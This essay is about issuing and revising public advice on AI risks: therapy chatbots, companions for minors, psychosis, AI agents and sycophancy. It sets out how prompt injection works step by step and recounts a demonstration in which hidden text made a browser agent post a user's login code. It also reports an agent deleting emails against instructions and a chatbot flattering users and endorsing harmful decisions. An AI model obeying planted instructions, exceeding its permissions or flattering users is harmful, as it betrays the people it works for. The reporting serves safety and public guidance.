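The theory about energy was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6 releases about 1,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so small tremors can't release enough to prevent a large one, and a swarm of them makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely. A large earthquake was still improbable, with perhaps a 1 or 2 percent chance over the following days. Researchers later calculated that evacuating a city at those odds is rarely worth the cost, except perhaps for the weakest buildings on the poorest ground. The officials were therefore right not to order an evacuation.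 But sleeping in a car for a night is a small inconvenience, and the reassurance led people to give up a precaution they had chosen for themselves.

In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested, since nobody can predict earthquakes. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld this. That seems a better division of blame, although the scientists could have corrected him in public. One of them had said at the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. De Bernardinis could have repeated that on television and added, without predicting anything, that anyone in an old house who felt safer outside should go out.

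A psychiatrist who tells a journalist that "there is no evidence that chatbots cause psychosis" may mean that nobody has done a proper study, but a patient with bipolar disorder will probably take it to mean that chatting all night is safe. A reassurance needs evidence, just as a warning does. Someone without evidence for either can say, "We don't know, and this is what I would do in the meantime."

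### Who should speak

The best person to give the warning is usually someone whom the audience already trusts and who has nothing to gain from it. In the tornado interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, but they were no more likely to take shelter. For people who have had psychosis, the obvious messenger is their own doctor or nurse, who also knows whether a chatbot is their only company at night. Someone who has been through a psychotic episode could help write the warning, since psychiatrists may not notice which phrases sound insulting or frightening.

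A health agency should write the warning, and AI companies should pass it on. The companies can reach far more users than any clinic can, and can reach them during a conversation. But they also lose business if people chat less, and may face lawsuits if they admit to a danger.

Other speakers have interests too. A psychiatrist may be a paid witness in a lawsuit against a chatbot company or sell a competing app. Østergaard proposed the hypothesis about chatbots and delusions, so he gains some credit if it proves right. That doesn't make him wrong, but a newspaper that quotes him should mention this interest.

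Disclosing a conflict of interest only partly remedies it. In one experiment, people advised others on the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the others guessed too high. When the advisers had to reveal this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the listeners didn't discount the advice enough. It is better to choose someone without the conflict than to disclose it.

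### When a warning mentions suicide

Some of the best-known chatbot cases ended in suicide, and the way people write about suicide can contribute to further deaths. A 2020 review that pooled earlier studies found that suicides rose by about 13% after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Most people in chatbot cases are not celebrities, so the effect may be smaller, but a story published worldwide could still reach many vulnerable readers.

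Guidelines for journalists covering suicide recommend leaving out the method and the place, avoiding dramatic headlines, not attributing a suicide to a single cause, and telling readers where to get help. Leaving out the method is harder in stories about chatbots because reporters often have the transcript. Quoting a chatbot's remarks about a method shows how badly it behaved, but also passes the information on. A reporter can instead write that the chatbot "discussed methods" without giving the details.

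The headline "Chatbot drove teenager to suicide" breaks the rule about single causes and makes a claim that a transcript can't prove. "Parents of teenager who died by suicide call for safer chatbots" is accurate and still alerts readers to a possible danger. It also helps to include stories of people who felt suicidal and got through it, since there is some evidence that such stories protect readers.

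A notice must also avoid cutting off someone's only source of support. "Stop using chatbots if you feel suicidal" tells people to give up a source of support when they most need it. "Please contact a person", with a phone number that is answered day and night, offers them another one and is good advice whether or not chatbots turn out to be dangerous.

### Changing the advice or taking it back

Speed matters in correcting an alert that is plainly wrong. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro describe a mistaken evacuation alert during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Officials corrected it after 22 minutes, but false alerts kept going out because of a technical fault. In Ontario five years earlier, millions of people waited nearly two hours to learn that an alert about a nuclear power station was a mistake.

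The correction also has to tell people whether they are still at risk. Insurance Journal (2023) reports on a study of messages that withdrew a false earthquake alert. People mainly wanted to know whether they were safe, but the word "canceled" left them unsure whether an earthquake might still come, and "investigating" made them wonder what had gone wrong. *Are we safe yet?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a message sent after an alert reduced fear and anger and made the sender seem more credible. Messages about what had happened and what to do next worked better on many measures than messages about the status of the alert.

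People who acted on a false alarm can feel foolish, as Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) points out, so it recommends being open about why the warning was wrong. If studies cleared chatbots, the agency could withdraw its notice like this:

> In December 2026 we advised people who have had psychosis or mania to finish long chatbot conversations before bedtime. Doctors suspected that these chats could make the illness worse. Two large studies have now found no sign of that, so we are withdrawing the warning. If you followed it, you took a sensible precaution given what we knew then. Losing sleep can bring on mania, so going to bed on time is still worthwhile.

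When the agency withdraws a warning, it should send the notice to the clinics, newspapers and companies that carried the original. A woman who gave up her evening chats with an AI because her nurse told her to is unlikely to check the agency's website a year later. If nobody tells her about the change, she will go on following advice that is no longer justified.

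## Testing four pieces of advice given to AI users

Between April 2025 and November 2026, a children's media organisation, psychologists, psychiatrists and cybersecurity agencies told people to change how they use AI. None had complete evidence. Whether each was right to speak depends on what it knew at the time, what its advice could prevent, what people lose by following the advice, whether the advice reaches those at risk, and whether anyone has arranged to review it.

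### Chatbots as therapists

The first recommendation in the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment, though it says people may use them alongside professional treatment. The association admits that studies of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT used methods that "do not allow for strong conclusions".

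This admission weakens the advice less than it might seem to, because the association's main point was that nobody had shown chatbots could do a therapist's job, and the thinness of the evidence supports that point. People who offer a treatment normally have to show that it works. A year later, that evidence was still lacking. GAO reports that two companies advertise an FDA designation that allows faster review of their therapy chatbots, but the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. It had authorised more than 1,200 other AI-enabled medical devices by November 2025. The lack of authorised chatbots doesn't show that chatbots fail to help, because the makers of general-purpose chatbots don't claim to treat anyone and so have had little reason to apply.

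A bigger problem is that the advice offers nothing to people without a therapist, because a chatbot can't supplement care they aren't getting. Nearly half of American adults with a mental illness got no treatment in 2024, according to figures cited in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). The association seems aware of this, since it notes that a chatbot may be some young people's only private outlet and asks researchers to study whether AI can safely support patients on long waiting lists.

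How much these people would lose by following the advice depends on how well chatbots work. In a 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, summarised in Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice*, 92.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. But users would probably rate a flattering chatbot highly even if it was bad for them, so trials are better evidence.

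Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that the university's researchers built for therapy. They gave 106 people access to it and compared them with 104 people who had the same conditions but no access. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in users with generalised anxiety. Almost three-quarters of the users had no other treatment. The 51% compares users' symptoms before and after the trial, so part of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The researchers checked the conversations and were ready to intervene, which nobody does for a person using ChatGPT at home. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

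Other results are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. Eight studies of anxiety showed practically no effect. Results also vary widely between users. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot, linked to the company Slingshot AI, that had no control group. Depression fell sharply on average among its 299 users, but 57% of them were in a group that didn't respond to treatment.

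All of these chatbots were purpose-built, while most people use something like ChatGPT. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned adults to nine conversations with ChatGPT over three weeks (60 people), a therapy app (44) or nothing (43). On one depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the untreated group, about as much as the therapy-app group did. ChatGPT had no clear effect on a second depression questionnaire, on anxiety or on well-being. The participants knew which group they were in, so hope may account for some of the improvement. No one reported any harm, but zero cases among 60 people are compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 5%.

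The trial also left out anyone in psychiatric treatment, who may be most at risk from chatbots. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Those with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more chatbot behaviour that made harm easier, and relied on chatbots more. The same advice is therefore unlikely to suit everyone, because the best evidence of benefit comes from people with milder problems, while reports of harm are more common among people who are more seriously ill.

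Most of the people in that survey were already receiving care. They turned to AI mainly because they didn't want to burden others, so telling them to see a professional wouldn't address that concern. An adviser who wants them to talk to a person has to address it, for example by pointing out that crisis line staff are there to take such calls.

The association's advice is sound for anyone choosing between a therapist and a chatbot. For someone who has neither, the association would have done better to say that chatbots are unproven, that they may help a little with mild depression, and that nobody should depend on one in a crisis. It also recommends that patients tell their doctors which chatbots they use, which takes almost no effort and would help researchers too.

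The association represents psychologists, who could lose work to chatbots, although its expert panel included people from AI firms. The association set no date for reviewing the advice. A review after one year could have considered the ChatGPT trial.

### Companions for under-18s

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. On 30 April 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, advised that nobody under 18 use them. It had tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products with experts from Stanford's medical school, according to its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025). The testers easily got past the age checks and drew the companions into sexual exchanges. The companions also gave dangerous advice and claimed to be real. In The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says*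 (2025), a Stanford psychiatrist said that one companion would play out sex between an adult and a minor.

Some of these test findings are enough evidence for a parent to act on. If an AI companion will have a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old, that is a good reason to keep it off a child's phone, even if no one has measured how often this happens or what effects it has.

Common Sense Media also warned that AI companions could worsen mental illness and create compulsive attachments, but its tests can't show that. Lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. In *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends*, published by Tech Policy Press, the organisation cites a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after falling in love with a companion. Such a death is a strong reason to investigate, but it can't show what would have happened without the companion.

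The few experiments on companions suggest small average effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to their loneliness or their relationships. That is some evidence against both a large average harm and a large average benefit. Three weeks is too short to show what years of use would do to a teenager.

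One objection is that Common Sense Media tested particular platforms but applied its conclusions to all social companions and to similar features in products such as video games. A carefully designed companion might not have the same faults.

Advising teenagers not to use AI companions is also difficult because so many already do. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of teenagers had tried one and over half used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. A flat prohibition might make those teenagers less willing to tell a parent about it, though nobody seems to have measured this. Common Sense Media also recommends that parents talk to teenagers about the risks, which is probably more useful for a family whose child already uses a companion.

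On balance, the advice was reasonable when Common Sense Media gave it. Most teenagers have other ways to amuse themselves, so they lose little by giving up a companion. An isolated teenager may lose much more, so a parent who takes the companion away should try to put something in its place.

The advice had a condition instead of a review date. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford group, said that children should not use companions "until there are stronger safeguards". This is better than nothing, but it doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough. When Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in November 2025, parents couldn't tell from the condition whether a similar change at another company would make its product acceptable. To its credit, Common Sense Media (2025) kept testing, and the same month it judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers'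 mental health support, while acknowledging that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide.

### Long sessions and people prone to psychosis

Psychiatrists have advised people prone to psychosis to limit or avoid long chatbot sessions. Some have given vaguer advice, such as Østergaard, who told them to be very careful, which leaves patients to guess what that involves.

In mid-2025 this advice rested on a few patients, some transcripts and a plausible mechanism. By late 2026 it was probable that chatbots make psychosis worse in at least some patients. Even with the least favourable guesses in the earlier worked example, the threshold for advising this group was no more than 40%. Those numbers were invented, but the advice would still be worthwhile unless the loss from shortening a late-night chat were much larger than in the example.

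One reason to limit the length of sessions is that a chatbot's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged of its own in August 2025. In one test this happened with GPT-4o but not with GPT-5.2, so the reason doesn't apply equally to every model. Protecting sleep is a better reason, because losing sleep carries the same risk of mania whichever chatbot someone uses.

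The evidence better supports advice to limit chatbot use than advice to avoid it. Some of the Danish psychiatric patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, and nobody has shown that short daytime chats cause harm.

People can follow this advice only if they know they are prone to psychosis. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis seemed to be made worse by chatbots were in their first episode, and many may have had no reason to think that a warning about psychosis applied to them. Someone who is becoming manic may also feel too well to heed it. The advice should therefore go to relatives and doctors as well. The American Psychological Association asks clinicians to bring up chatbots with patients, and tells parents to watch for social withdrawal, talk of an AI friend and changes in sleep.

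Psychiatrists have given this advice individually, in editorials and interviews, so no one is responsible for reviewing it. A patient who read it in a newspaper in 2025 may never find out whether psychiatrists still recommend it.

### Giving agents access to accounts and files

Personal AI agents such as Muse and OpenClaw, two of the examples in AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026), connect to people's accounts to manage email, browse websites and make bookings. On 6 November 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) and two other government agencies issued an advisory on using such agents safely. According to Lee's *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (2026), the main points are that users should connect only the apps the agent needs, restrict its access to sensitive accounts, and tell it to ask permission before it deletes or shares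 files.

Australia had gone further in August. After an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It also said a person should review and approve what an agent does. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May, the agency and its counterparts in allied countries had told organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

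A single incident would be a poor basis for advice about psychosis. It can be enough for advice about agents because anyone with the right skills can reproduce the flaw. The best-known example is prompt injection, which works like this:

1. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document.
2. The user asks the agent to do something harmless, such as summarising the page.
3. The agent reads the hidden text and mistakes it for an instruction from its user.
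4. The agent carries out the instruction, using whatever access the user has given it.

In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail account and posted both in a reply to the comment. An attacker could then have taken over the account the code was for.

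Agents don't post login codes on Reddit by coincidence, so researchers don't need to compare this result with a background rate. They can remove the hidden text, check that the agent behaves normally, and put the text back. This rechallenge takes minutes and, on a test account, harms nobody. The demonstration is sound if the agent runs with ordinary settings, an attacker could realistically plant the text, and other researchers get the same result.

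A demonstration still doesn't show how often people will suffer the harm. This matters a great deal with drugs, since a possible reaction may be extremely rare. It matters less when someone causes the harm on purpose. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 attempts, a thief who emails it to 100,000 agents can expect it to work about 1,000 times.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. The Australian agency warns that an agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but goes against what the user intended. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails although she had told it to check with her first. Her report is anecdotal, but it is enough to show that telling an agent to ask permission doesn't always work. A setting that prevents the agent from deleting anything is safer than telling it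 not to.

The Singapore advice takes a few minutes to follow and leaves the agent useful, so it would be worth giving even if attacks were uncommon. The Australian version makes the agent less useful, because an agent that can't access anything sensitive can't sort email or pay bills. That version suits people who don't know how to restrict an agent's permissions. Both versions depend on users reading what they approve, and someone who gets 50 requests a day will probably start clicking "yes" without looking.

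| | No chatbot as therapist | No companions under 18 | Limit long sessions | Limit agents' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence at the time** | Little on general-purpose chatbots | Product tests and a few cases | Case reports and transcripts | Repeatable demonstrations |
| **Harm it could prevent** | Bad treatment, missed care | Sexual content, dangerous advice, perhaps dependence | Worse psychosis or mania | Theft, lost or leaked files |
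| **What people lose** | Possibly their only support | Little for most, more for isolated teenagers | Some late-night company | Some convenience |
| **Audience** | Everyone | All minors | People at known risk | People who use agents |
| **Arrangement for review** | No date | A vague condition | Nobody responsible | New notices in May, August and November 2026 |

Researchers can also show on demand that a chatbot endorses delusions, by sending it a delusional message and reading the reply, but they can't show in the same way that the reply makes anyone ill. The demonstration is enough to justify asking the company to fix its chatbot, even when the evidence is too weak to justify a public warning that chatbots cause psychosis.

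### When the company should change the product

When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, changing the product was clearly better than advising users. OpenAI later said the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since called the release the wrong decision.

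The testers' impressions were a kind of anecdotal report, and OpenAI gave them too little weight against its numbers. They would have been poor grounds for a public warning, but they were good enough for delaying an update by a week, since users lose almost nothing by waiting that long.

OpenAI acted quickly once users complained. It changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the older version, which took about a day. A public warning would have protected far fewer people. If half of all users had heard it and a tenth of those had followed it, it would have protected 5% of users. Restoring the older version also protected users who were already convinced that the chatbot had chosen them for a mission, and a warning would probably have protected few of them.

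But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the advice people have already received from it. Someone whom ChatGPT encouraged in late April to stop taking medication still had that advice in their chat history in May. An AI company could contact everyone who used the faulty version heavily, as CDC did with the parents of recently vaccinated infants. A short message could say that the model agreed too readily and that users should check any important decision they made with its help.

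Changes to a product can also hurt users, who have less choice about accepting a change than about following advice. Some people felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI gave paying users the old model back. A company that removes a feature people depend on should therefore warn them first, unless the feature is doing serious harm.

Going to the company first is therefore usually right, unless people could be seriously harmed before it acts. Public advice is also the better choice when nobody knows how to fix a flaw completely, as with prompt injection, or when nobody can recall the product. For example, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after its maker releases a safer one.

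Many problems need changes by both users and companies. GAO notes that sycophancy has no universal off switch. Users can reduce it with custom settings or prompts, and companies can adjust the system prompt and the signals they use in training. Experts can tell users about those settings, but most people never change a default, so persuading the company to change the default would do more good.

Legislatures can also force companies to act. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures that year, 16 of which became law. Product rules can protect children whose parents never hear of Common Sense Media's advice. But they also affect adults, for instance by making them prove their age, so the rules need stronger evidence than advice to parents does.

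### How advice goes stale

Good advice about AI can become wrong when the models change. "Don't discuss your delusions with ChatGPT, because it will agree with you" was good advice when GPT-4o was the default. Some newer models are much less likely to agree, so a patient who follows that advice today may be avoiding a chatbot that would urge her to see her doctor. Reassurance can also become outdated. A psychiatrist might tell a patient that the current model is fairly safe, and the company could release a more flattering one a month later.

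Suppose a company replaces its main model twice a year, and each replacement has a 30% chance of changing the behaviour that some advice is about. The advice then has a 49% chance of still fitting the product after one year, and a 24% chance after two. The real percentages are unknown, but even if they were much smaller, a warning without a review date would become unreliable within a few years.

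Evidence of benefits also goes out of date. Kuta and colleagues studied GPT-4o. They finished recruiting in February 2025 and published in April 2026, by which time most people no longer used that model. Their result is still the most direct evidence on whether ChatGPT relieves depression, but a newer model might work better because it flatters less, or worse because people find it cold and stop talking to it.

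Researchers could avoid some of this delay by running shorter studies, but these can miss harms that develop slowly. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial that compared versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot with and without generative AI for two weeks, with no follow-up. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the US Congress's research service, notes that much of what is known about chatbot interactions comes from short-term studies or from the companies, and suggests that Congress could fund longer studies. A three-year study that starts now will report on models that have probably been replaced several times. It will be more useful if the researchers record which model each person used and how much it flattered them, since findings about flattery may also apply to later models.

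The wording of advice also affects how long it stays useful. "Avoid GPT-4o" was out of date for most users within months. "Be wary of a chatbot that agrees with everything" will apply as long as some chatbots are sycophantic, and "finish long chats before bedtime" will apply as long as people need sleep. The security agencies' advice should also last fairly well because it concerns what an agent can access. For example, an agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, even if the underlying model changes.

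Advice is fairly easy to keep current when it concerns flaws that researchers can demonstrate. They can repeat the same hidden instruction or delusional conversation whenever a company releases a new model, and have results within days. They should keep some of the tests private, because a company might otherwise train its model to pass them without fixing the flaw. They should also run the tests on the app that the public uses. If a model passes, the adviser can relax the warning for that model and keep it for the others.
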